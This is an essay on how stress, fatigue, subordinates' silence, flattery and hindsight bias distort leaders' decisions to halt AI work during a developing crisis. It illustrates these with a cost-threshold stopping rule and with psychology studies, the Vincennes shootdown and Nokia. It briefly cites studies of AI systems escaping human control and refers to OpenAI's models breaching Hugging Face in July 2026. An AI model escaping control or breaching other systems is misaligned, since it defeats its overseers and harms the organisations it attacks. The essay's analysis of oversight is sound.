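# How stress, silence, motivated reasoning and weak oversight impair leaders' judgement in a developing AI crisis

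## What counts as impaired judgement in a developing AI crisis

A developing crisis is the period between the first signs of a serious danger and general agreement that the danger exists. During that period, somebody has to decide whether to carry on, slow down or stop. Psychologists and organisational researchers attribute leaders' misjudgements of danger to stress, subordinates who keep quiet, wishful reasoning and boards that do not check, among other causes. The problem is pressing in artificial intelligence (AI) because companies are building systems whose abilities and failures are hard to predict, and few people have the power to halt the work.

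The leaders in a developing AI crisis include the chief executives of AI companies, who decide whether to train, release or withdraw a system, and the boards that can overrule or replace them. They also include government ministers, who can intervene where the law allows, and the national security officials who advise ministers on the danger. Few of them run the tests or read the logs themselves, so they act on what other people report.

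The early signs of an AI crisis are hard to read. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), a study of how governments prepare, says that experts disagree by orders of magnitude about AI timelines, new capabilities can emerge abruptly, and failures take unpredictable forms. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect an AI system escaping human control, points out that the bodies responsible for overseeing AI often lack the means to detect this. The AI labs and cloud companies that generate the most telling signals have no duty to share them.

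There is also no agreed threshold for raising the alarm. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that in April 2025 President Xi Jinping called for systems of early risk warning and emergency response for AI, which would need such a threshold. Officials can tie a flood warning to a water level, but companies and governments share no comparable measure for AI, although some AI companies have promised to watch for capabilities that might let a system undermine human control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) warns that without an agreed definition of "loss of control", people may fail to recognise early warning shots. There may also never be a distinct moment of crisis if human oversight erodes gradually, as *Signals in the Noise* notes.

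A needless halt costs money, drives away customers, and makes the next warning less credible. But waiting for certainty may use up the time in which a halt would have helped.

### The stopping rule

A simple rule gives a standard for such decisions. Let p be the probability of harm if the activity continues, L the loss if the harm occurs, and C the cost of halting. Carrying on has an expected loss of p × L, while halting costs C for certain. If halting averts the harm, a leader should halt when

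p × L > C, which is the same as p > C / L.

The ratio C / L is the stopping threshold, the probability of harm above which halting is worth its cost. Suppose a halt would cost $50 million (C) and the harm would cost $2 billion (L). The threshold is 50 / 2,000, or 2.5%. At a probability of 4%, carrying on has an expected loss of $80 million, which is more than the cost of halting, so the leader should halt. At 1%, the expected loss is $20 million, so the leader should carry on.

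When the possible loss is much larger than the loss from halting, even a low probability of harm justifies a halt, so "it will probably be fine" is no argument for carrying on, even if it is true. Most justified halts will therefore look unnecessary afterwards. If a leader halts whenever the chance of harm is 4%, about 96 in 100 of those halts will have stopped something that would have done no harm.

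American negligence law contains nearly the same rule. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand made liability depend on whether the burden of a precaution was less than the injury multiplied by its probability. *The Hand Rule And United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* (Feldman and Kim, 2002) notes that law and economics scholars treat the opinion as the first use of cost-benefit analysis to determine negligence.

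If a halt removes only half of the risk, perhaps because a competitor carries on with the same work, the threshold in the example doubles to 5%. Waiting for more information can be the best choice, and is a mistake only when harm is likely enough to occur before the information arrives. Suppose the probability of harm is 4%, a test due in a week will show whether the system is dangerous, and a halt at that point would cost $60 million. If no harm can occur during the week, waiting has an expected cost of $2.4 million (4% of $60 million), far less than halting today. But if three of the four percentage points of risk fall within the week, waiting has an expected cost of $60.6 million (3% of $2 billion plus 1% of $60 million), and the leader should halt at once.

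Nobody can measure p for an event that has never happened, but to apply the rule a leader only needs to know whether p is above or below the 2.5% threshold. If advisers' estimates range from 3% to 30%, they all support a halt despite the wide disagreement. The decision is hard when credible estimates fall on both sides of the threshold.

### Bad judgement and bad outcomes

A leader's judgement is impaired when it departs from what the evidence and stakes known at the time supported, whatever the outcome. In the example, continuing at a 1% risk of disaster is a good decision, even though disaster will follow one time in a hundred. A leader who continues at 20% has decided badly, even if no disaster follows, as will happen four times in five. Halting at 0.1% out of fright also shows impaired judgement, because it is more cautious than the evidence supported.

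Applying this definition to real events is difficult, because people who assess a decision usually know how it turned out. People who know an outcome tend to think it was more likely than it looked beforehand, which is called hindsight bias. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; first published in 1975) describes the classic experiments. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the British campaign of 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four possible outcomes. One group was not told what had happened. Each of four other groups was told that a different one of the outcomes had occurred, which was true for only one group. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage.

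Students who were not told the outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, compared with 57.2% among those who read that the British had won. Across four events, students gave an outcome a higher probability when told it had happened in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The reported outcome also affected which facts students considered relevant. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of this detail at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won.

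Most of them could not undo the effect when asked. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it, and their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. In a third, students who knew the outcome guessed the answers of others who did not, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth collected predictions about the trips. When asked weeks or months later, the forecasters remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had happened. The memories of people who lived through a crisis therefore need as much caution as outsiders' verdicts.

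Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success was a 2021 study in which Chen and colleagues tested 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. In *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) repeated the second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference between the groups, with a pooled estimate of 0.12. The strength of the bias in short written vignettes remains uncertain.

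Outcome bias is a separate error, and the evidence for it is firmer. People show this bias when they rate a decision by its result despite knowing everything the decision maker knew. They can do so even if they have the probabilities right. Baron and Hershey (1988) ran five experiments on the bias in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician chose a bypass operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Of the eight students questioned afterwards, seven said that outcomes should not count, but their ratings had also shown the bias.

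Baron and Hershey also tested gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where there is nothing more to know, because the students might have suspected the physician of knowing something more. A man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from 30 to −30, raters gave his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The last experiment set the result against the quality of the reasoning. Each of 111 students imagined a partner who drew cards for them both, first from a deck of unknown composition and then from an ordinary one, or the other way round. Leaving the unknown deck makes more sense after a losing card than after a winning one. Yet among students whose partner started with the unknown deck and won, 13 became more willing to let the partner decide for them again and one became less willing. Among those whose partner started with it and lost, three became more willing and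 12 became less willing.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. The average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. Experts also show this bias. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, took 21 anaesthesia cases and wrote a second version of each, changing only the severity of the injury. Experienced anaesthesiologists were about 30% more likely to call the care substandard when the injury was severe and permanent.

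Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested the stopping rule by asking 76 Stanford students whether a city should pay $100,000 a year for a bridge operator who could prevent a $1 million flood. The instructions stated the resulting threshold, a 10% chance of a flood in a year. One group heard the evidence as a planning committee before any flood. The others heard practically the same evidence as jurors after a flood, and were told to use only what the city could have known when it decided. Of the planners, 24% chose to pay for the operator, while 57% of the jurors held the city liable for not having done so. For some jurors, the judge also warned about hindsight and asked them to imagine other ways events might have gone, but 56% of them still found against the city, compared with 58% of the other jurors.

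The gap does not show which group was right. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people may underestimate events that have not happened yet, in which case the committee was too relaxed and the jurors were closer to the truth. People can also learn from hindsight, since an accident is evidence that such accidents happen.

The main difficulty in judging leaders' decisions after a disaster is mostly in judging the warnings they received. Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the American failure to foresee the attack on Pearl Harbor, wrote in a passage that Fischhoff quotes: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." Before the event, it is mixed in with many others that point elsewhere. Anyone reading now about the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 already knows which warnings came true, but the leaders at the time did not. A fair account therefore has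 to include what else they were hearing and how often similar warnings had come to nothing. Accounts of disasters are also a skewed sample because, as Baron and Hershey remark, societies rarely set up commissions of inquiry into decisions that turned out well. Cases in which leaders ignored the same signals and nothing followed mostly go unrecorded.

When outsiders do not know what a decision maker knew, a bad outcome is reasonable evidence of a bad decision. Baron and Hershey add that this holds especially when the decision maker has a motive to hide the facts. AI companies hold much of the relevant evidence privately, so a serious accident is a good reason to open an inquiry. The verdict should then rest on what the inquiry finds in records from before the accident.

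### Where judgement can fail

The stopping rule also helps locate an error. Take the $50 million halt again, and suppose a company's test results, read properly, imply a 5% probability of a $2 billion harm. The chief executive should halt. If the company carries on, the decision may have gone wrong in any of four places.

A chief executive may underestimate a risk because the test results never got past staff two levels below. An estimate of 1% may then be sensible given the information the chief executive has. Or the results may arrive, and the chief executive may wrongly lower the estimate from 5% to 1% by explaining away the worrying ones.

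A leader may also estimate the risk correctly but weigh the costs badly. A chief executive who vividly feels the $50 million cost of halting, but pictures the harm as only $500 million, has a threshold of 10% and won't halt at a 5% risk. This failure is the hardest to establish from outside, because people can reasonably value losses differently, and a leader who accepts a risk because rivals are taking it may have weighed the costs accurately. Finally, everyone may agree that the risk is above the threshold, yet no halt follows because the meeting ends without an order or nobody carries the order out.

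All four failures look the same from outside because in each the company carries on, but they need different remedies. A chief executive who never receives bad results needs better reporting, however open-minded they are, but better reporting won't help one who explains those results away.

The factors that impair judgement work at three levels: the person, the group that decides, and the organisation that supplies the information and carries out the decision. An estimate of 1% where the evidence supports 5% could come from one executive's reasoning, from board members who talked each other into a lower estimate, or from a chain of managers who each softened the report a little. In the last case, the chief executive may have reasoned correctly, but the decision still counts as impaired because the evidence available to the company supported a halt. Kamin and Rachlinski explain that negligence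 law similarly considers what the defendant should have known at the time.

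## Stress, fatigue and the narrowing of attention

An executive with good information and no motive to misread it can still misjudge a risk because of their physical state. Acute stress is a short-term physical and mental response to a demand that seems greater than one's ability to cope. It depends on how the person sees the demand, so the same emergency can stress one executive and leave another calm. *Decisions Under Distress*, a psychology experiment, distinguishes threat, in which people feel unable to cope, from challenge, in which they find a situation demanding but manageable. When estimating unknown quantities, participants in the threat state stayed closer to their own first guesses than those in the challenge state did.

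Acute stress often occurs with time pressure, heavy workload and lost sleep, but each of these can occur without it. Time pressure is a shortage of time for a decision, and workload is how much a person must attend to at once. An experienced trader may face a lot of both without feeling stressed. Langholtz's (2025) chapter on urgent decisions also lists complexity and uncertainty, which can make a decision hard even for a calm person.

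Chronic stress lasts for weeks or years, as an AI crisis could. Most experiments cover only the first hour or two after a stressor, so their results may not hold for chronic stress. In an experiment with 355 American adults, *Does perceived chronic stress really impair decision-making capacity?* found no credible link between chronic stress in the normal range and performance on a demanding choice task.

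### What acute stress does to thinking

The body responds to a stressor at two speeds. Within seconds, the nervous system and the adrenal glands release noradrenaline and adrenaline, which make the heart beat faster. This response fades within minutes of the stressor ending. A slower chain of hormones releases cortisol, which frees up stored energy. Cortisol starts to rise within minutes and stays high for 40 to 60 minutes after the stressor ends, according to Doroc, Yadav and Murawski in *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity*. A leader who feels calm again half an hour after a shock may therefore still have raised cortisol.

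Stress changes activity in the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain, which supports working memory and cognitive flexibility. Leaders need working memory, the ability to hold and update information in mind, to compare conflicting reports. They need cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch to a new rule or way of thinking, to drop a theory that no longer fits the evidence.

*The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) pooled 51 studies with 2,486 participants. Acute stress lowered working memory by 0.20 standard deviations, so the average stressed person did worse than about 58% of unstressed people. The drop was 0.30 standard deviations in tasks that demanded a lot of working memory and close to zero in the others. Stress also lowered cognitive flexibility by 0.30 standard deviations, but that estimate comes from only six studies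 with 280 people.

Stress also made people worse at ignoring irrelevant information, but better at holding back a habitual action. These two results are less secure because Dang (2017), in a commentary on *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, argued that Shields and colleagues had put several tests in the wrong category. Shields (2017) disputed this in *Response*.

Cortisol alone does not seem to explain the harm. When researchers gave people cortisol, it had no overall effect on these abilities, even though a small dose raises cortisol four or five times as much as stress does. Low cortisol therefore does not mean that a person is thinking clearly.

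The psychologist Giora Keinan studied the effect of stress on decisions more directly in 1987, giving 101 undergraduates a series of decision problems on a computer. Students under stress more often answered before they had looked at all the options, and they went through the options in a less orderly way. There was no time limit, so time pressure cannot explain these differences. The way students searched was related to whether they answered correctly.

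Doroc and colleagues combined stress with time pressure. They had 42 people, mostly students, solve 72 puzzles after a stressful mock job interview and another 72 after a mild version of it. They had up to 40 seconds per puzzle to decide whether any combination of items would reach a target value without exceeding a weight limit. Every puzzle had a correct answer, so participants' taste for risk could not affect their scores.

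The main analysis covered the 27 people whose cortisol clearly rose under stress. Each additional standard deviation in cortisol response was associated with a 1.7 percentage point drop in accuracy. The drop was 4.5 points when participants ran out of time and 0.7 points, too small to distinguish from zero, when they did not. Doroc and colleagues found this difference while exploring the data afterwards, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

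Stress may also change how much risk people accept. In 2016 Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand pooled 32 datasets on decisions under uncertainty, with 1,829 participants. Stressed people took more risks and made worse choices, by 0.17 standard deviations on average. *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States* notes that the effect appeared only when taking more risk was a disadvantage. Individual studies disagree widely. *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions* lists some that found stressed people more cautious and others that found no difference. Shields (2016) found that stress improved everyday decision-making.

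In a developing crisis, leaders have to notice when something they thought was safe has become dangerous. In an experiment described in Neuroscience News' *Stress Diminishes Our Capacity to Sense New Dangers*, participants learned that one image came with electric shocks and another was safe. The next day the researchers swapped the two, and stressed participants were slower to learn that the formerly safe image now signalled a shock. People under stress are also worse at telling their correct decisions from their mistaken ones, according to *Self-Knowledge Dim-Out*, so they may not realise when they need a second opinion.

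Most of these effects are small. A stressed leader will probably still order a halt when the risk is far above the stopping threshold. Stress is more likely to change the decision when the evidence puts the risk close to the threshold, or when the leader has to combine many reports to estimate the risk.

### Sleep loss

In a crisis that lasts for days, lost sleep may do more harm than acute stress. In *One Night of Sleep Loss Impairs Innovative Thinking and Flexible Decision Making*, Yvonne Harrison and James Horne (1999) had ten healthy, well-trained volunteers play a realistic marketing game in two 36-hour trials, one with a night's sleep and one without. To do well, players had to revise their plans as the market changed. After 32 to 36 hours awake, they repeated the same mistakes and struggled to grasp new developments, and their performance collapsed.

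The same volunteers did as well as ever on a test of critical reasoning. A tired chief executive may therefore understand a safety report and still fail to change course in response. Ten people is a small sample, but *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables* (Julian Lim and David Dinges, 2010) pooled 70 articles and also found that reasoning holds up better than other abilities. Sleep loss caused far more lapses of simple attention (an effect of 0.78 standard deviations) but had little effect on the accuracy of reasoning (0.13).

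### The curve of stress and performance

Many textbooks show a curve on which performance peaks at a moderate level of stress, and credit it to Robert Yerkes and John Dodson. Their 1908 experiment measured how quickly mice learned to enter a white box instead of a black one, where they received an electric shock. Yerkes and Dodson varied the strength of the shock and how hard it was to tell the boxes apart.

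When the boxes were easy to tell apart, mice learned faster as the shocks got stronger. When the boxes were harder to tell apart, mice learned fastest with a medium shock, and the strength that worked best fell as the task got harder. The experiment used only a few mice in each condition, and it did not measure stress or how well an animal performs a task it already knows. Later psychologists relabelled the strength of the shock as "arousal" or "stress". The popular single curve leaves out the result for easy tasks.

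The psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann proposed that people weigh information most carefully under moderate stress. Tait (1986), in *Strategic Organizational Decisions and Stress*, tested this with questionnaires from executives at 263 medium-size manufacturers that had opened or expanded plants, or were planning to. Of four measures of careful thinking, only the number of alternatives considered showed the predicted peak at moderate stress, and only weakly. The case for keeping a leadership team under moderate stress is therefore poor.

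### Threat rigidity

*Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton, 1981) extended the idea of narrowed attention from individuals to whole organisations. Threat rigidity is the tendency of people and organisations under threat to use less information, centralise control and fall back on routine. When a threat causes stress and anxiety, people attend to a few prominent signals, interpret them in light of what they already expect, and consult fewer sources. Meanwhile, senior managers take over more decisions and enforce standard procedures more strictly.

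This response can work well if the threat is familiar and the routine suits it, but it fails when circumstances have changed and the organisation needs a new response. Staw and colleagues based the thesis on earlier studies of individuals, groups and organisations, and did not run a new experiment to test the whole sequence.

Threat rigidity suggests that a company that is losing will stick to its routine, whereas prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, seems to predict that it will take bigger risks. They found that people often gamble to avoid a certain loss. In one of their questions, 92% of respondents preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 Israeli pounds to a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble costs more on average.

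The two theories can both be right, because people can use less information and also accept more risk. *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making* describes experiments in which people under time pressure looked at less information and became more willing to gamble over losses. Sticking to routine can also be the risky choice. If an AI company's routine is to keep training larger models, both theories could predict that it will continue.

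But neither theory implies that threatened leaders will always carry on. Kahneman and Tversky also found that people give small probabilities too much weight, which helps explain why they buy insurance. A leader who must choose between a certain $50 million loss and a 4% chance of losing $2 billion faces much the same choice as someone buying insurance, so prospect theory would predict that the leader halts. More fearful people also tend to take fewer risks, with a correlation of 0.22 across 136 pooled results from 9,544 people. Threat rigidity is therefore more useful for predicting how a threatened organisation handles information than how much risk it will accept.

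### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter coming to attack.

The ship's Aegis combat system, which linked its radar, computers and weapons, had recorded the aircraft's movements accurately. The aircraft was climbing, and was above 13,000 feet when Captain William Rogers fired. But the officer tracking it reported that it was descending, and three colleagues believed the same. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the first such report came only 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire. The main Aegis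 screen did not show altitude or speed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report to Show Human Error in Downing of Airbus, ABC Says*, so an officer had to call them up on a smaller screen.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, wrote that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. The inquiry estimated that Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and the decision to fire, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The newspaper's *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that objects were falling and lights were flickering in the control room as the ship leaned at 32 degrees in a sharp turn.

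The case fits the laboratory findings well. The crew had to track many things at once with almost no time, and they failed to revise an early conclusion when new data contradicted it. But they also had ordinary reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of a possible attack that weekend. The ship also picked up a military identification signal, most likely from a fighter on the ground, and an operator wrongly attributed it to the airliner. Another sailor checked the published flight schedule and missed the flight, which had left 27 minutes late.

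The report of a descending aircraft may also have a simpler explanation. In *The Fog of War*, the Navy historian Cox (2018) says that Rogers asked about the aircraft by its tracking number, 4474. By then the Aegis computer had given the airliner a different number and reassigned 4474 to an American jet descending towards its aircraft carrier, so the crew gave a correct answer about the wrong plane. *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, also examines whether mixed-up numbers caused the error. If they did, the main fault was in how the system labelled aircraft, though a calmer crew might have noticed the mistake.

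A nearby frigate, USS Sides, provides a rough comparison. Its crew also heard that the aircraft was an F-14, but its captain, David Carlson, saw that it was climbing and giving off no fighter signals, and concluded that it was an airliner. He did not pass this on because he assumed that the Vincennes had better information. The Sides was not in a gunfight, so the difference is consistent with an effect of stress. But the captains also differed. Rogers had a reputation for aggression and had taken the Vincennes into Iranian waters against standing orders.

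Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior American military officer, thought that knowing the correct altitude would probably not have changed the decision to fire. The aircraft was still approaching, it had not answered repeated warnings, and it could have attacked even from its true altitude. But Crowe had an interest in defending the crew, and he had wrongly told the press that the ship was in international waters. The Vincennes case is good evidence that a team under pressure can misreport accurate data, but weaker evidence that stress caused the deaths, because the crew might have fired anyway.

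### Do the results apply to experienced leaders?

Most of the laboratory evidence comes from students, and the stressor is usually unrelated to the decision. Participants might put a hand in ice water or give a speech, then solve a puzzle. *Complex Decision-Making Under Threat* (Laycock, 2025) suggests that this separation helps explain the mixed findings on threat and complex decisions. For a chief executive in a crisis, the stress comes from the problem they have to solve, so a narrower focus might even help.

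Studies of people in dangerous jobs have also had mixed results. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a 2026 review, cites a study in which shooting accuracy fell from 85% to 80% when the target could shoot back. But in *Assessment of Changes in Executive Functions and Attention of Cadets*, military cadets did better on a test of attention after a parachute jump. Age may matter too, since many leaders are much older than the students in the experiments. A pooled analysis of studies of older adults found no clear effect of laboratory stress on executive functions, but the estimate was too imprecise to settle the matter, ranging from a harm of 0.31 standard deviations to a benefit of 0.46.

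Leaders may also feel less stress than other people. Gary Sherman and colleagues (2012), in *Leadership Is Associated with Lower Levels of Stress*, compared 148 people who managed others with 65 who did not. The leaders had lower cortisol and reported less anxiety. Among another 88 leaders, those with more power had lower levels of both, apparently because they felt more in control. Power may protect people from stress, or calm people may be more likely to become leaders. But Sherman and colleagues measured leaders in ordinary conditions. A leader who is used to feeling in control could find losing it in an AI crisis especially hard.

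The psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues studied 156 decisions by experienced fire commanders to learn how experts decide well under pressure. In about four out of five cases, the commanders did not compare options. They recognised the type of fire, thought of an action that usually works, imagined how it would play out, and went ahead if they saw no problem. Klein (1993) describes this process in *Decision Making in Action*, a collection of research on decisions outside the laboratory. His account weakens one lesson of Keinan's experiment, because an expert who acts before considering every option may be deciding well.

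This kind of recognition depends on past experience, however. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein agreed that intuition is trustworthy only when the situation contains regular cues to what will happen next and the person has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Fire commanders see many fires and quickly find out whether they judged them correctly, but nobody has that kind of experience with an AI system escaping human control.

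Some skills should still carry over, because parts of an AI crisis will be familiar. An experienced security chief knows how to investigate a breach, and an experienced chief executive knows how to withdraw a product. It is hard to predict how far these skills will transfer. *Task, person, and experiential characteristics drive the transfer of learning* (LaFollette, Frank and colleagues, 2026) finds that transfer depends on the task, the person and their experience. Expertise can also mislead people when a new danger resembles an old one. The Vincennes crew wrongly believed they were seeing a familiar pattern, an attack by an F-14.

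### Stress exposure training

The Vincennes disaster led the US Navy to fund the research programme Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Johnston, Paris and Smith, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, describe its plan to combine training with displays that support decisions. Crowe had also recommended changing the Aegis displays so that commanders could separate crucial information from the rest. Whether stress or mixed-up tracking numbers caused the altitude error, better displays could help.

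In stress exposure training, trainees usually learn how stress affects people, then practise coping skills, and finally use those skills under gradually increasing pressure. Teri Saunders and colleagues (1996), in *The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance*, pooled 37 studies, with 1,837 participants in total, of a closely related method. The training reduced anxiety about performing (a correlation of 0.51) and improved performance under stress (0.30).

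Some evidence also suggests that the benefits of stress training carry over to new situations. James Driskell, Joan Johnston and Eduardo Salas (2001), in *Does Stress Training Generalize to Novel Settings?*, found that trained people still did better when they faced a new kind of stressor or a new task. But these were short laboratory tasks with clear measures of success, and it is unknown whether such training would help a chief executive decide to halt an AI project on uncertain evidence.

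A crisis exercise must also cause real stress to train people for it, and a realistic scenario may not be enough. In research for the dissertation *Performing when it matters*, standing at a great height in virtual reality reliably caused participants stress, but a detailed combat simulation did not.

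## Why bad news does not reach the leader

A calm and well-rested leader can still misjudge a risk if subordinates withhold or soften bad news. This behaviour, called upward silence, depends on a difference in rank, unlike when executives or board members, as equals, talk each other out of their doubts.

A warning can fail in three ways. The person who notices a problem may never mention it. Managers may tone the warning down as they pass it on, so that "the system failed the test" becomes "the test needs more work". Or the leader may receive the warning intact and dismiss it. Dismissal often leads to silence, because staff who see a colleague ignored or punished learn not to raise problems themselves.

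A leader with good reason to think that the risk is below the stopping threshold should carry on, even if some employees warn against it.

### Why people hold back

People hesitate to pass on bad news even when they did not cause it and have nothing to lose. In *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information* (1970), the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser asked students to tell a fellow participant about an important phone call. Students who had heard that the news was good tended to say so, while those who had heard it was bad tended to mention only the call and leave the experimenter to explain.

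Rosen and Tesser called this the MUM effect, short for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, they designed the study to rule out other explanations, such as the messenger's relationship with the recipient or an obvious punishment for delivering the message.

The effect also appears when the messenger and recipient never meet. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979) describes an experiment in which researchers left postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt, as if someone had lost them. When the message was important, people in every city except Madrid forwarded more cards with good news than with bad news. When the message was unimportant, it made no difference whether the news was good or bad. This pattern is worrying for a developing crisis, in which leaders most need to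 hear the serious bad news.

In a later experiment with 309 people, *It's More Than Self-Presentation* found that people were about as reluctant to give bad news whether the recipient had contacted them face to face, by text message or by e-mail. The results suggested that they were more afraid of distressing the recipient than of looking bad. If so, replacing a meeting with a written form will not remove the reluctance.

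Employees have further reasons to keep quiet. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. The most common reason, which 30% mentioned, was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer. A quarter thought that speaking up would make no difference, and slightly fewer feared retaliation. The sample was small, and many of the issues were everyday ones such as a colleague's poor performance, so the 85% figure is weak evidence of how often people conceal a serious danger.

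Some employees keep quiet without any sign that their own boss would mind. James Detert and Amy Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, drew on 190 interviews at a multinational company, followed by surveys of other workers. They identified five unspoken rules:

- Do not criticise something the boss may have helped to create.
- Do not speak up without solid data or a solution.
- Do not go over the boss's head.
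- Do not embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Expect speaking up to harm your career.

After accounting for other influences, Detert and Edmondson still found that people who believed these rules more strongly were more likely to stay silent. People learn such rules over many years and jobs, so a new chief executive who sincerely wants to hear bad news may still not hear it.

The rule about solid data is especially harmful early in a crisis. In the earlier example, a 4% chance of disaster was enough to justify a halt. But an engineer who thinks there is a 4% chance has nothing that looks like proof, and will probably wait for more evidence before saying anything.

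### Flattery and power

Leaders may also hear too much praise. *Set Up for a Fall* (2011), by Sun Hyun Park, James Westphal and Ithai Stern, combined surveys of executives at American companies with data on how the companies later performed. Chief executives who received more flattery and agreement thought more highly of their own judgement. They were also less likely to change strategy when the company did badly, and this persistence made them more likely to eventually lose their jobs.

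The study was not an experiment, so causation could partly run the other way, with managers flattering a chief executive because they already know he or she dislikes criticism. In either case, the leader gets less help noticing a failing strategy.

Power can also make leaders give less weight to advice. *The Detrimental Effects of Power on Confidence, Advice Taking, and Accuracy* (Kelly See and colleagues, 2011) reports four studies. In a survey of professionals, co-workers rated those with more power as less open to advice. In two of the other studies, people made to feel more powerful stuck more closely to their own first estimates, apparently because they were more confident in them. In the last study, their final answers were also less accurate.

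The weight a leader gives to advice can change a decision. Suppose a chief executive thinks the risk of disaster is 1% and the head of safety thinks it is 10%. If the chief executive weights the two estimates equally, the combined estimate is 5.5%, which is above the 2.5% threshold, and the company halts. If the head of safety's estimate gets a weight of only 15%, the combined estimate is 2.35%, and the company carries on. A chief executive may have good reason to trust their own estimate more, but the experiments suggest that power raises confidence without improving accuracy.

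Heads of government can have the same problem on a larger scale. In a podcast from the Texas National Security Review, *Psychological Biases in the Era of Nuclear Weapons and AI*, the political scientist Rose McDermott says that leaders who concentrate power in themselves tend to value loyalty over competence. An adviser chosen for loyalty is less likely to contradict the leader about a new danger.

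### Fear at Nokia

Nokia was the world's largest mobile phone maker when Apple launched the iPhone in 2007, and it lost the smartphone market within a few years. Timo Vuori and Quy Huy interviewed 76 people, mainly Nokia managers and engineers, for *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (2016). They concluded that fear had distorted what the company's leaders knew.

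Nokia's top managers feared competitors and investors, so they pressed for faster results. Middle managers feared the top managers, some of whom had a reputation for shouting, and did not want to look incapable. They kept quiet about problems with the company's ageing operating system, Symbian, or promised more than they could deliver. Top managers therefore overestimated what the company could build, and put too much effort into new phones for the next season and too little into a better operating system.

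This account has two weaknesses. Vuori and Huy interviewed people who already knew that Nokia had failed, so hindsight may have made the silence seem more important than it was. BlackBerry and Motorola also lost market share to Apple and Android phones, which suggests that even well-informed leaders might have struggled. The interviews are better evidence of how information failed to reach Nokia's leaders than of why the company lost the market.

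### How much to infer from silence

A leader who hears of no problems has some reason to think there are none, but the strength of that reason depends on how reliably employees and managers pass on bad news. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new AI system has a serious problem. If it does, there is an 80% chance that an employee reports it. The report must then pass through three levels of management, with a 60% chance at each level that the manager passes it on. Assume, for simplicity, that nobody reports a problem that does not exist.

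The probability that a real problem reaches the leader is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.173. The leader will therefore hear nothing about roughly 83% of real problems. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability of a serious problem when the leader has heard nothing:

(0.05 × 0.827) / (0.05 × 0.827 + 0.95) ≈ 4.2%.

Silence has barely lowered the original 5%. Now take a leader who assumes that managers pass on every report. This leader expects to hear about 80% of real problems and calculates:

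(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95) ≈ 1.0%.

If the stakes are the same as in the earlier example, the stopping threshold is again 2.5%. Nobody has lied to either leader, but the one who knows how reports get lost should halt, while the one who assumes they all get through will carry on.

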